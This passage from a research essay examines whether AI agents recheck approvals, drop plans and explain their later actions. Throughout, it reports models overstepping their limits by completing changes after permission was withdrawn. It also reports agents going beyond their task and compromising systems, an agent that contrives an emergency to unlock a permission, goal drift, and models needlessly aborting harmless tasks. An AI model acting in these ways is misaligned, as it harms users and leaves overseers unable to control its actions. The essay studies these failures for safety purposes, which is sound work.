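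The product has to compare the action with what the person approved as well as recheck the facts, because in the larger group of cases the facts hadn't changed.

The advisories don't show how common either fault is. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, and Santos-Grueiro classified the advisories himself. He excluded four others because their wording allowed a different reading. An AI agent that independently applied his rules agreed with him on whether to include 18 of the 21 advisories. None of the 17 involves mixing two approvals, as in the ticket example. That appears only in cases he constructed.

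### Whether agents stop when permission changes

The main experiment tested whether the agents would respect a change in their permission. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. The instructions allowed that change only while the approval, and the conditions under which the owner gave it, still held. During each test run, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on. The agent received no signal, received a factual notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. Santos-Grueiro used separate records of what the services did, not the agents' statements, to determine whether each change was permitted.

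Each model had 36 runs of each kind. The table shows how many ended with the agent completing the task without permission, and in how many of the runs with a status tool it used the tool after the change:

| Model | Not told | Notified | Could query status | Used the status tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
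| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's service refused 107 of its 288 runs in the whole study. The service classed those runs as cybersecurity work, a category that also includes harmless security tasks. It refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs aren't a random sample.

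In 22 of the 36 runs behind the "not told" column, the owner withdrew the approval or cancelled the permitted path and the agent had no tool that could reveal this, so any agent that finished the task would have acted without permission. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the change by reading the data again or waiting for an unfinished step. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 8 of these without permission, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 9, Qwen 11, Gemma 13, and Claude Fable 5 completed 6 of the 11 that its provider answered. These 14 runs are a better measure of whether an agent rechecks before it acts, and the counts are still high for models told that the conditions had to hold.

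Giving agents a notice worked much better than letting them query the status themselves. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never completed a change without permission after a notice, but it did so in 22 runs when it had to query the status. GPT-5.6 Sol usually made the query, and its number of changes without permission fell to 2. Qwen may respond to notices better than its 15 failures suggest, because in 12 of them it had sent the final change together with the preparatory step, before a notice could reach it.

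Santos-Grueiro designed these tasks for the study and ran each only once per set-up, so the percentages aren't failure rates for ordinary work. The difference between runs with and without a notice is better supported, because it appeared in all five models, including when he compared only pairs of runs that were identical up to the change.

In another test, nobody intervened. The agent had approval for two changes to a ticket at version 7, and all five models sent both in one message. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer applied. LangChain made the second change anyway in all five cases. Step 3 of the database example is similar, because the agent's own authorised action makes a premise of its next action false.

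Whether the second ticket change was improper depends on what the owner meant the approval to cover. The test policy tied each approval to one version of the entire ticket, so any edit ended the approval. Under this policy, the software refused changes even after someone had edited a field that the agent had never read.

Ordinary measures of success can fail to detect a missing permission. In three customer-service tasks from a standard benchmark, Santos-Grueiro added a rule that the customer could withdraw access to the account, then withdrew that access just before the first change. Four of the five models still completed all three tasks. The official scorer gave them full marks because it compares only the final contents of the database.

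An agent can continue its task after a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models also fixed software bugs and published the fixes, in runs where the owner silently withdrew approval for the live version. A system that checked only the version of the code published all 12 fixes without permission, while a system that also checked the approval published none of them to the live version. In 11 of the 12 runs with the second system, the agent then published to a test site, which its instructions named as the alternative and for which it had separate approval. In the remaining run it stopped.

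The protected systems' record is perfect partly because the software that allows a change and the software that judges it apply the same rule. Santos-Grueiro also reports a rival's test in which a reimplementation of his system committed about 44.5% of actions invalidly. He replies that the test used a different policy and a different component to make the changes. His formal proofs are machine-checked, but they assume that the services report honestly and that the policy lists every fact that matters. For example, if the policy doesn't list "the record has a duplicate" as a premise, the system will approve all 1,200 deletions.

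### OpenAI's published rules on scope

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added principles for agents to it in September 2025, comparing an agent to a consultant who works under an agreed scope.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) requires the model and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The model may not go beyond this scope, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish the task within the scope, it must tell the user and ask for approval. Any agents it delegates work to must stay within the same scope and respect later changes, including an instruction to stop.

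Several of these rules apply when something changes partway through a task. A later message from the user overrides an earlier one that it contradicts or makes irrelevant, so "don't delete any more records" would end the database agent's permission. OpenAI also describes a user who tells the model to follow the instructions on a web page. An attacker has changed the page since the user last looked at it. The user's instruction still stands, but the user gave it with the earlier version of the page in mind, so the model should ask for confirmation before doing anything that could cause harm.

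Every scope must also have a time limit, after which the model stops until the user confirms a new one. This limits how long the model can act on an approval that no longer fits the situation, but it doesn't detect when the approval stops fitting. If the user gave the database agent an hour and it removed the 90 duplicates in ten minutes, the approval would remain in force for another fifty minutes.

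OpenAI suggests storing the scope in a structured record with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and restrictions on particular tools. The record has no separate field for the facts an approval depends on, so a developer would have to put "only while each record has a duplicate" in the free-text field, where ordinary code couldn't easily check it.

OpenAI has since revised the document. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) contains the company's announcement of a revision on 29 October 2026, which reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and changed the part on side effects. The 2025 wording is therefore evidence of how OpenAI approached agents, but it may not match every rule now in force.

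Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI stated in 2025 that its production models didn't yet fully reflect the document. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation went beyond what their task permitted and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Whether rechecking wears users out

If an agent asks for new approval before every action because the earlier one may have gone stale, users may stop reading the requests. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. It gives no measurements, but if the warning is right, asking more often could lead to more approvals and less actual oversight.

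Rechecking an approval doesn't require asking for a new one, which answers much of the objection. Commit-time authorization checks the existing approval, and software can do this without involving the user. The database agent could therefore leave the 60 records that are now the only copies in place, report them, and finish without asking anything. If it had a reason to delete them, it could ask one question about all 60: "These records had duplicates when you approved the deletion, but are now the only copies. Should I still delete them?"

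The user can also include the condition in the original approval, for example, "Delete each listed record if it still has a duplicate when you reach it." OpenAI recommends settling the most important uncertainties early. In its example of booking a business trip, the model sends one message proposing the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, then works within those limits.

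A standing approval, such as an "always allow" button, saves the user from repeated questions. It can fit the same scheme if the system records exactly what the user allowed and derives a separate permission for each action from that record. Some of the product faults that Santos-Grueiro collected show how this goes wrong. One product remembered which program the user had allowed but not the arguments, so a later command could run the same program with different ones.

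The choice of premises also affects how often an agent needs a new approval. In a test of three systems, Santos-Grueiro compared approvals tied to the facts relevant to one action with approvals that lapsed when anything in the service changed. The approved action could still proceed after all nine harmless changes with the narrower premises, but after none of them with the broader ones. If the database agent had to seek a new approval whenever anyone edited any customer record, most of its requests would be unnecessary.

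Agents can cause the same problem by being too cautious. In an experiment with 54 harmless tasks, models had to commit or abort an action without checking anything further. GPT-5.6 Sol aborted all 54 because it could not recheck the facts first, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 aborted 32. If an agent asked its user about every such doubt, the user would soon click "yes" without reading. Giving the agent a way to check the facts itself removes the need for many of these questions.

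An agent can also ask less often if its mistakes are easier to undo. When a user wants old promotional emails deleted, OpenAI has the model suggest archiving them instead. The database agent could likewise archive the listed records for a month before deleting them permanently, which would give the user time to notice a wrong removal. The agent would need to check again at the end of the month, because the approval might no longer apply by then.

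These measures work one action at a time. Surapani and colleagues say that limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions is one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. The user asked for both of the database agent's deletions, so a system that checks them separately will miss the conflict unless their premises cover it.

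## When the agent's own earlier steps become the reason to continue

Suppose the database agent now works from a corrected list and has deleted 600 of the 1,110 duplicates. The user asks why it is still deleting records. The agent could name the duplicates and the approval, but it could also point to what it has already done and answer, "This was the plan," or "I'm more than halfway through." Such an answer offers one of the agent's own earlier steps as a reason for the next one. An earlier step can seem to justify a later one in four ways:

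| What the earlier step did | Example | What the agent might say |
|---|---|---|
| Settled a plan | The agent chose to delete the records one at a time | "That is how I decided to do it" |
| Created a duty | The agent opened a temporary administrator account | "I opened it, so I have to close it" |
| Used up resources | The agent spent $400 of computing time on one way of matching records | "Stopping now would waste the $400" |
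| Produced an emergency | The agent started a removal job with a faulty filter, and the job is deleting active customers | "I have to take the database offline to stop it" |

The open account and the runaway job give the agent new reasons because its earlier steps changed the state. The $400 already spent is a reason to continue only if spending it changed what the remaining work will cost. Plans are the disputed case, since philosophers disagree about whether deciding to do something affects whether one should do it.

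### Why agents keep to their plans

In the planning theory of Bratman (1987), which influenced both philosophy and AI, intentions are the elements of partial plans that an agent fills in over time. Someone who intends to visit Japan next month treats the trip as settled and goes on to think about tickets and hotels. The intention is a default. New information can reopen the question, but without any, the person simply acts on the intention when the time comes. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, sets out three considerations that Bratman gives in favour of this stability:

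- Acting on an intention changes the world, often in ways that make it more sensible to continue. Bratman calls this the snowball effect.
- Reconsidering takes time and attention, and it may unsettle other plans that depend on the intention.
- People can't deliberate about everything, so they rely on habits about when to reconsider. Habits that lean towards leaving settled questions alone make them more effective overall.

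The snowball effect can make "I'm more than halfway through" a good reason to continue, because the agent's earlier steps have reduced the work that remains. In the earlier bulk-queue example, the agent had 810 records left when the queue cleared, so the five-minute bulk job was faster than deleting them one at a time. If only 210 had been left, the agent should have carried on, since deleting them one at a time would have taken 3.5 minutes. The two methods take the same time at 300 records.

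The other two considerations concern the effort of rethinking, which an agent has to weigh much as it weighs the effort of checking a premise. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes a design by Bratman and two colleagues for a planning program that takes this effort into account. A filter removes options that conflict with the program's current plan, but a separate component can override the filter and send an option back for deliberation. For example, someone has bought train tickets to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a concert at home. The override would put the concert back among the options, but the person could still choose the musical.

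The override has to take less effort than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate from scratch every time. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. For the database agent, a message that the bulk queue has cleared could be such a signal. The basic loop of a language-model agent has no such filter. The model chooses again on every turn, and whether it keeps to its plan depends on what its context contains.

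Stability can also be a fault when the surroundings change quickly. Makowski therefore proposes plasticity as a further norm for plans. Under this norm, an agent should weigh its chain of intentions against the demands of its environment. This seems especially relevant to an agent whose own actions keep changing that environment.

### When to drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, gave exact conditions for when an agent may drop a goal. An agent $x$ has a persistent goal $\varphi$ if it has chosen to make $\varphi$ true later, believes that $\varphi$ is false now, and will not give up the goal until it believes either that $\varphi$ is true or that $\varphi$ never will be. In symbols, the definition is

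$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{P-GOAL}(x,\varphi) \equiv{}& \text{CHOOSE}(x,\text{LATER}\,\varphi)\ \wedge\ \text{BEL}(x,\neg\varphi)\ \wedge\\
&\text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,\varphi)\vee \text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg\varphi),\ \neg\text{CHOOSE}(x,\text{LATER}\,\varphi)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here BEL stands for belief, $\Box$ means "always", and $\text{BEFORE}(p,q)$ means that $p$ comes true before $q$ does.

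*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* calls an agent that drops its goals only under these two conditions "fanatically" committed. Cohen and Levesque also let a goal depend on other beliefs, so the agent may drop the goal when it no longer holds the belief that led it to adopt that goal.

The difference determines what happens to the database agent's 1,200 listed records. Suppose its goal is for all of them to be gone. After step 3, this goal is still unmet and achievable, so a fanatically committed agent goes on to delete every record, including the 60 that are some customer's only copy. If the agent instead holds the goal for each record relative to the belief that the record has a duplicate, it can drop the goal for 90 of them. The erasure requests then give it a new goal of deleting 30 of those 90. But all the conditions concern what the agent believes, so even the relative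 version fails if the agent hasn't noticed that the duplicates are gone.

### Whether deciding creates a reason

When the agent answers "because that was the plan", it treats its own decision as a reason. Most philosophers who have written on the question reject this. According to *On the Normativity of Intentions*, Bratman raised the objection in his 1987 book, and the philosopher John Broome later called it the bootstrapping objection. Broome's argument can be set out in six steps:

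1. Suppose that intending to do something is a reason to do it.
2. A person has no reason for or against some act, and happens to decide to do it.
3. By the first step, the person now has a reason to do it, and still has no reason against it.
4. The balance of reasons therefore favours the act, so the person ought to do it.
5. But simply deciding to do something can't make it the case that one ought to do it.
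6. So the supposition in the first step is false.

Broome asks, "How could you create a reason for yourself out of nothing?" In another of his examples, the reasons weigh slightly against a trip to Paris, but someone adds them up wrongly and decides to go. They discover the mistake before they have spent anything, so surely they should change their mind. But if the decision were itself a reason, it could tip the balance, and they should stick to a plan they now know to be mistaken.

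Someone who defends the idea that intentions are reasons can reply to the Paris example that perhaps the decision did create a reason to go, but discovering the mistake created a stronger reason to think again. Similarly, an intention to poison a rich uncle for the inheritance may fail to provide a reason because it is wicked, which leaves open whether ordinary intentions provide reasons. The case with no reasons either way is harder to answer like this, because nothing is wrong with the decision. In that case, the defender has to reject step 5 and accept that deciding can settle a tie. This may not be much of a concession, because in a tie the person does nothing wrong by going ahead.

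Broome's own view is that rationality requires a person's attitudes to fit together, without the intention adding a reason for the act. Let $E$ mean that someone intends an end, $M$ that they intend the means they believe necessary for it, and $R$ that rationality requires something. Broome accepts the first of these formulas and rejects the second:

$$R(E \rightarrow M) \qquad\qquad E \rightarrow R(M)$$

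Suppose the company requires a backup before any permanent deletion, and the agent intends to delete the records. Under the first formula, the agent must either make the backup or give up the deletion. Under the second, the intention alone would require the backup, even if deleting the records were a mistake. An agent that explains a backup by saying "I need it for the deletion" has shown that the two steps are consistent, but it still has to show that the deletion is right.

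Another explanation of why intentions seem to matter, which *On the Normativity of Intentions* associates with Joseph Raz, is that an intention only reflects reasons the person already had. On this view, someone who decides to phone a colleague and then doesn't has gone wrong only if those reasons favoured the call. The paper instead defends the minority position that people often create reasons by deciding.

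Bratman has since changed his mind about part of the objection. In later work he argues that taking the means to one's ends is part of governing oneself. If people have reason to govern themselves, an existing intention can sometimes give them a reason to take the means to it, and this reason doesn't depend on how useful the result is. The argument assumes an agent whose self-governance matters. The database agent works towards a goal the user set, so it's hard to see how the argument would give it a reason to delete a record when the user's goal gives it none.

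### Whether an agent has to stick to its decision

Even if having decided to do something is not a reason to do it, abandoning the decision without good cause might still be irrational. Philosophers test this claim on choices where neither option is better but the two aren't exactly equal. Suppose some customers have two records, and the database agent must decide whether to keep the older ones, which have the order history, or the newer ones, which have the current address. Neither choice is clearly better, and the agent decides to keep the older records. Before deleting anything or learning anything new, it considers switching to the newer ones.

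| Philosopher | When the agent may switch |
|---|---|
| Michael Bratman | Only if its reasons support the alternative better |
| Luca Ferrero | Also if its reasons support the alternative just as well |
| John Broome | After it has reconsidered, though the intention must not simply lapse |
| Sarah Paul | Occasionally without good reason, since sticking to decisions is prudent advice and no strict requirement |
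| Sergio Tenenbaum | At any time, because there is no separate requirement to persist |

The argument for the strictest view is that a decision is supposed to settle the question. Someone who picks one film, switches to another on the way to the cinema and then switches back has not settled anything. A critic can reply that this person's mistake is that they will end up seeing no film, which is already a failure of ordinary means-end reasoning. Bratman answers that even a single unsupported switch is irrational, whether or not it does any harm. Paul takes the middle position that people need to keep their decisions often enough to remain capable of making commitments, which permits an occasional lapse.

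Once the agent has deleted 600 of the newer records, it has a further reason to continue, because a database that mixes the two choices would be harder to use. This snowball effect can make sticking to the plan reasonable even on Tenenbaum's view, so the dispute is mostly about the time between deciding and acting.

The positions also agree about the 60 records that are the only copies. Even on Bratman's strict view, an agent may drop an intention in favour of a better-supported alternative, including doing nothing. Leaving those 60 records alone is better supported than deleting them, so the agent can't defend deleting them by saying it had decided to.

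### Duties that earlier steps create

When the agent opened the temporary administrator account, it created a situation that will cause harm if nobody acts. The user never asked the agent to close the account. The reason to close it is that the account exists, anyone who obtained its password could read or delete customer data, and the agent no longer needs it. These facts can change. If an employee has started using the account for an audit, for example, closing it would interrupt their work.

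A duty of this kind can outlast the plan that led to it. If the user cancels the deletion, the account is still open. But the duty doesn't automatically give the agent permission to act on it. If the user has said "make no more changes to the system", the agent should report the open account and ask whether to close it.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, studied how often agents leave safety-critical actions undone. They use "obligation" for any such action that a task requires and the agent hasn't performed. Some obligations come from the agent's own steps. In one scenario, an agent decrypts a backup of customer invoices into an ordinary file so that it can restore missing ones. The agent needs that file until the last stage of the recovery, but must then delete it because another job on the same computer could read it. Other obligations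 come from the task itself. For instance, an agent that added a "Remember me" option to a web application failed to make the server reject expired sessions. The study's figures cover both kinds, so they don't measure self-created obligations alone.

In a preliminary test by Feng and colleagues on security-sensitive programming tasks, 56.92% of GLM-5.3's working solutions left an obligation unfulfilled and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned these labels, so the exact proportions are less certain than the general pattern.

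For the main experiment, they ran agents based on four models on 1,000 software tasks and kept 5,684 valid trajectories. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out trajectories with unfulfilled obligations and listed the obligations. Two experienced software engineers then checked and corrected the lists, agreeing on the complete list for 82.2% of trajectories before they discussed their differences. The benchmark has 120 trajectories with a total of 339 unfulfilled obligations, and 120 matching trajectories with none.

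Fourteen models then read the trajectories and listed whatever the agent still had to do. Claude Opus 4.8 found the largest share of the obligations, at 48.97%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest rate of complete and correct lists, at 10.00%. Three models built to detect unsafe behaviour found at most 5.60% of the obligations. Feng and colleagues suggest that training on forbidden actions had not taught these three models to look for required actions that were missing.

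Two conditions made the task harder. The results below are averages over five of the models:

| Trajectories | Obligations found | Complete and correct lists |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4 actions after the earliest obligation arose | 42.82% | 12.41% |
| More than 16 actions after it arose | 25.48% | 3.87% |
| One obligation | 58.33% | 30.83% |
| Five obligations | 23.56% | 0.00% |

The drop over longer distances is what one would expect if models lose track of early steps, but some of it may come from the number of obligations. Feng and colleagues measured distance from the earliest obligation in each trajectory, and a trajectory with five obligations is more likely to have an early one.

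The models in this test judged another agent's finished work. To see whether a list of obligations would help an agent still at work, Feng and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B on 186 programming tasks and intervened when it first tried to stop. Without intervention, 6.5% of its solutions both worked and passed the safety tests. A general request to recheck for safety problems raised this to 8.1%. A list of obligations from Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 12.4%, and a list from ObligationGuard, a small model they had trained for this purpose on 40,000 synthetic examples, raised it to 15.1%. Nearly all the improvement with ObligationGuard came from the 39 solutions that already worked but were unsafe, 16 of which became safe.

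A specific reminder helped the agent more than a general one. When an agent's own actions create a duty, such as closing an account it opened or restoring a protection it switched off, ordinary software could supply the reminder by recording each action and the condition for reversing it. This record would also help the agent explain its later actions. An agent that finds an unfamiliar administrator account late in a task needs to know whether it opened the account before it can say, "I'm closing this because I opened it at step 3 and no longer need it."

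### Emergencies that the agent caused

Suppose the runaway removal job is deleting more active customers every minute, and the agent can stop it only by taking the database offline. This will close the company's online shop for ten minutes, but it's clearly better than letting the job continue. It would be the right action no matter who had started the job. In this case the agent started it, without first testing the filter on a few records. "I'm protecting customer data" is a true and sufficient justification for going offline, but it leaves out the agent's part in causing the problem.

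Criminal lawyers have long discussed people who create the circumstances that give them a legal defence. *Exculpation as Inculpation* (Christopher, 2017) gives the example of someone who taunts another person into attacking in order to kill the attacker in self-defence. According to Christopher, the law mostly refuses the defence to people who contrived it, while most theorists would grant the defence for the killing but punish the person for having contrived the situation.

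In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, Alexander (2012) thinks these cases raise no special theoretical problem. If we assess a person's culpability separately at each time they act, we can find them culpable for what they did at $T_1$ and blameless for what they did at $T_2$. Their blamelessness at $T_2$ has no bearing on whether they were culpable at $T_1$.

This approach also suits an agent that has to choose its next action. If its earlier carelessness cancelled the justification for going offline, the agent would have to let the job keep deleting customers. Refusing the defence might deter people from contriving emergencies, but it gives no sensible guidance to anyone already in one.

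The hard part is judging the earlier act. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, Robinson (1985) proposed statutes to put the theory into practice, but acknowledged that they raised troublesome questions about complexity and proof. A court has to establish what someone knew and intended before the emergency began. An agent's trajectory provides some of this evidence, such as whether the agent tested the filter and which warnings it had read when it started the job, but what the agent wrote about its intentions is still a self-report.

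The agent's responsibility depends on what the trajectory shows. If it tested the filter and the job ran out of control because of a hidden fault in the database software, it bears little blame. If it skipped the test, it was careless. In the worst case, it acted deliberately. Suppose the company lets the agent take the database offline only in an emergency. The agent wants it offline to speed up its own work, so it starts a runaway job to create an emergency. Finkelstein and Katz's *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats* treats contrived defences as part of a more general question about how the parts of a plan relate to its overall aim. A reviewer who checked only the agent's last step would find a real emergency and a permission that seems to cover it. To see what the agent did wrong, the reviewer has to consider both steps and the aim that connects them.

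A full explanation has to include the agent's own part in the emergency. The agent might say, "I'm taking the database offline because a removal job is deleting active customers and no other command has stopped it. I started that job at step 5 without testing its filter." The first sentence justifies the action. The second doesn't affect that justification, but the user needs it to decide whether to let the agent continue and how to prevent a repeat. Even when the agent is blameless, the user needs to know which step caused the problem.

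### Money and effort already spent

A sunk cost is a cost that no available choice can recover. The sunk-cost error is to count it as a reason to continue. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) illustrates the error with two friends who have tickets to a basketball game several hours away when a severe snowstorm strikes. The more they paid for the tickets, the more willing they are to make the dangerous drive, although the money is gone whether they go or stay home.

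Suppose the database agent has spent $400 of computing time on one way of matching records, and finishing will cost another $300. A different method would give the same result for $200, starting from scratch. The agent should switch, because the choice is between spending another $300 and another $200. If it continues in order not to waste the $400, it will spend $100 more than it needs to.

Past spending does matter when it has changed the costs or benefits still to come:

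| What the first $400 led to | Cost to finish the current method | Cost to switch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that either method can reuse | $300 | $200 | Switch |
| An index that makes the rest of the current method cheaper | $100 | $200 | Continue |
| A contract with a $150 cancellation fee | $300 | $350 | Continue |

The agent has spent $400 in every row, but its reason to continue is the index in the second row and the fee in the third. A fixed budget can also affect the choice. If the company allows $650 in total, the agent has $250 left, which is enough for the new method but not for the old one. Past spending can also be evidence. If the agent first estimated that the old method would cost $250 altogether, it should doubt its current estimate that $300 more will finish the job.

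An agent that says "I've already spent $400 on this" has not fully justified continuing. It needs to say what the money has changed, for example that the index is built and finishing the work will cost only $100.

### Whether language models escalate

People who are responsible for a failing investment tend to put more money into it, a pattern that psychologists call escalation of commitment. Barkett and colleagues adapted a classic experiment on it for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The model played a financial executive with $10 million to invest in one of two divisions of a company. It then learned how the chosen division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. In a comparison condition, the model took over from a predecessor who had made the first investment. Each combination had 500 trials, and the average amounts for the division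 that received the original money were:

| Who made the first investment | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

In the original experiment, people put the most additional money into a failing division when they had made the first investment decision themselves. But the model gave the failing division about half a million dollars less when it had made the first choice itself.

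Another of their experiments had the opposite result. The model played a vice-president who had championed one division for over twenty years. That division was declining while another gained momentum. The character owned stock options tied to the declining division, feared losing their job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

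This is weak evidence of a sunk-cost error. The model had only read that its character made the earlier investment. The stock options also gave the character a personal interest in supporting the division, regardless of past spending. The experiment had no version without these pressures, so it can't show which of them influenced the model. It does suggest that tying an agent's identity to a project in the prompt can affect how the agent allocates resources.

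Barkett and colleagues also had two copies of the model discuss the decision. They report that the pair escalated in 99.2% of trials when the two were equals and 46.2% when one was only an adviser. But their figures for these trials are inconsistent. One division's average share is 0.992 in one group and 0.462 in the other, which would make about 0.73 overall, but they list the overall average as 0.487. The result is weak evidence until someone resolves this discrepancy.

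Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model read about a failing project and chose whether to continue or abandon it, with and without a sentence saying that someone had already invested in the project. Bose also varied whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the project was a textbook case or an invented one, and whether the model received a personality description, which made twelve combinations with 160 responses each. The sentence about prior investment made no difference to the rate of continuing in nine combinations and a difference of at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three, compared with about 35 points in people.

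However, the choice was easy because the descriptions stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. If a model abandons such a project almost every time, one extra sentence is unlikely to change the result. The finding shows that past spending didn't override a clear recommendation to stop, but the result might differ in a closer decision.

The two studies differ in several ways that matter for an agent:

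| | Barkett and colleagues, investment experiment | Barkett and colleagues, vice-president experiment | Bose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model make the first investment? | Yes, in half of the trials | No | No |
| How did past spending appear? | As the model's own earlier choice, or a predecessor's | As part of a character's life story | As one sentence in the prompt |
| Did the prompt say which option was better? | No, it gave financial results | No, but it described one division as declining | Yes |
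| Result | No escalation | Strong preference for the failing division | No effect |

Only the investment experiment tested whether a model favours a course because it chose that course itself, and it found a slight tendency in the other direction. The model in that experiment made only two choices, both about imaginary money. A coding agent that has worked on one approach for forty steps has a context full of its own work, including arguments for the approach and partial successes. Neither experiment reproduced that, and both used models older than the current ones.

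### Drifting away from the goal

An agent's earlier actions may also influence it because they are still in its context. After 600 deletions, the database agent's context may contain 600 nearly identical commands and one early instruction to keep a record for each customer. That repetition could make the model more likely to delete another record, regardless of its goal. This could be a form of goal drift, a gradual shift in what an agent pursues without an instruction or a decision to change it.

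Mouseli and Moayedi's file-lock experiments provide some evidence that an agent's own text can have this effect, since Qwen3-8B moved newly locked files more often when its outdated notes stayed in the context. But they tell us more about stale beliefs than about changing goals. Removing old text doesn't fully solve the problem either. Salle and colleagues found that the summaries that replace it often drop the user's instructions.

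Drift is hard to detect by comparing each action with the one before it. Suppose the database agent moves from "delete duplicates" to "delete records that look like duplicates" and then to "reduce the number of records". Each change is small, so a check has to compare the current action with the user's original instruction. The software can store that instruction outside the context and show it to the model again.

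Drift also violates Broome's modest requirement on intentions, because the agent loses its original goal without reconsidering it. The agent then has no decision to report. If the user asks why it is deleting a customer's only record, it may answer that this reduces the number of records, which is a goal the user never gave it.

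## How an agent's explanation of a later action is built

Even if the database agent names the right goal, it hasn't explained much. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, warn against answering "why did you do that?" with "because it got me closer to the goal", since this only states the obvious. Every step of a sensible plan brings the goal closer. A user who asks about step 4 wants to know why the agent is taking it now, given what it has done since the user approved the deletion at step 2.

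### What the explanation has to contain

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, use the term "explainable agency" for an agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning that produced them. Their typical case is a robot that carries out a mission with little or no supervision and then answers questions at a debriefing. They consider this far harder than explaining single choices as they arise, and they divide it into four abilities:

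| The agent must be able to | In the database example |
|---|---|
| Explain its planning, including the alternatives and what it expected from each | It chose to delete the listed records instead of leaving both copies, and expected every customer to keep one record |
| Report what it did, in as much detail as the user needs | It listed 1,200 duplicates, got approval and removed the long-inactive records |
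| Explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted | Its own removals took away the duplicates of 90 listed records, so it no longer deletes the whole list |
| Use concepts that people find familiar | "This customer would have no record left" |

The explanation "These are duplicates, and you approved it" covers a little of the first two rows and nothing of the third. For the third, Langley and colleagues want the agent to store its actions, the options it considered, and the events that led it to revise its plan. But the database agent didn't notice that anything had gone wrong, so it would log step 3 as a routine success.

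*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, gives evaluators a procedure for judging a change of plan. They find the observation that triggered the change, decide whether it made the old plan insufficient, and check whether the new plan fixes that specific problem. The procedure doesn't help with an agent that should have changed its plan but didn't.

Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, adds that an explanation must give the agent's actual reasons, not plausible ones made up afterwards. An agent that finds the 30 erasure requests only after deleting the records should therefore answer, "I deleted these as duplicates, which was a mistake. I have since found requests that would have justified deleting them." Langley also considers policies learned from large training sets too opaque for proper explanations. By that standard, a language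 model choosing actions on its own could not properly explain them, although the software around the model can still record the premises and options it was given.

Langley calls an agent "justified" if it follows society's norms and explains its actions in terms of them. His example is a driver who runs red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital and defends this by saying that saving a life had priority over traffic law. The database agent needs norms too, because it has to mention the company's erasure policy to explain why it treats the 30 records differently from the 60.

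Methods designed to explain a single prediction don't meet these demands. They can show which inputs influenced an action, but Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that they don't show how the action serves a long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. Chaduvula and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a simple model to use the kinds of fault in an agent's run to predict whether it would succeed. An attribution method could rank the kinds of fault by their influence across all runs but couldn't locate what had gone wrong in a particular one. Baier and colleagues list two open questions that arise at step 4: how an agent should account for side effects that its model of the task left out, and how it should explain a change of plan.

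### Building an explanation from beliefs, desires and preferences

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a program that builds an explanation from an agent's own records. A BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent stores its beliefs and goals explicitly and chooses among plans that a developer has written. The plans form a tree with the main goal at the top and individual actions at the bottom. Some goals require the agent to complete every branch below them, while others require it to choose one. A branch may have a condition for choosing it, and each action has preconditions and effects.

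In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann's office has better coffee, available only when she is in. The shop has good coffee that costs money. Ann is out, a colleague's card is available, and the agent has money. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee.

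To explain why the agent fetched its own card, the program collects three kinds of factor:

- Desires are the goals above the action in the tree. The program skips goals that only offer a choice, because "I want coffee" is less informative than "I want kitchen coffee".
- Beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible, plus the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
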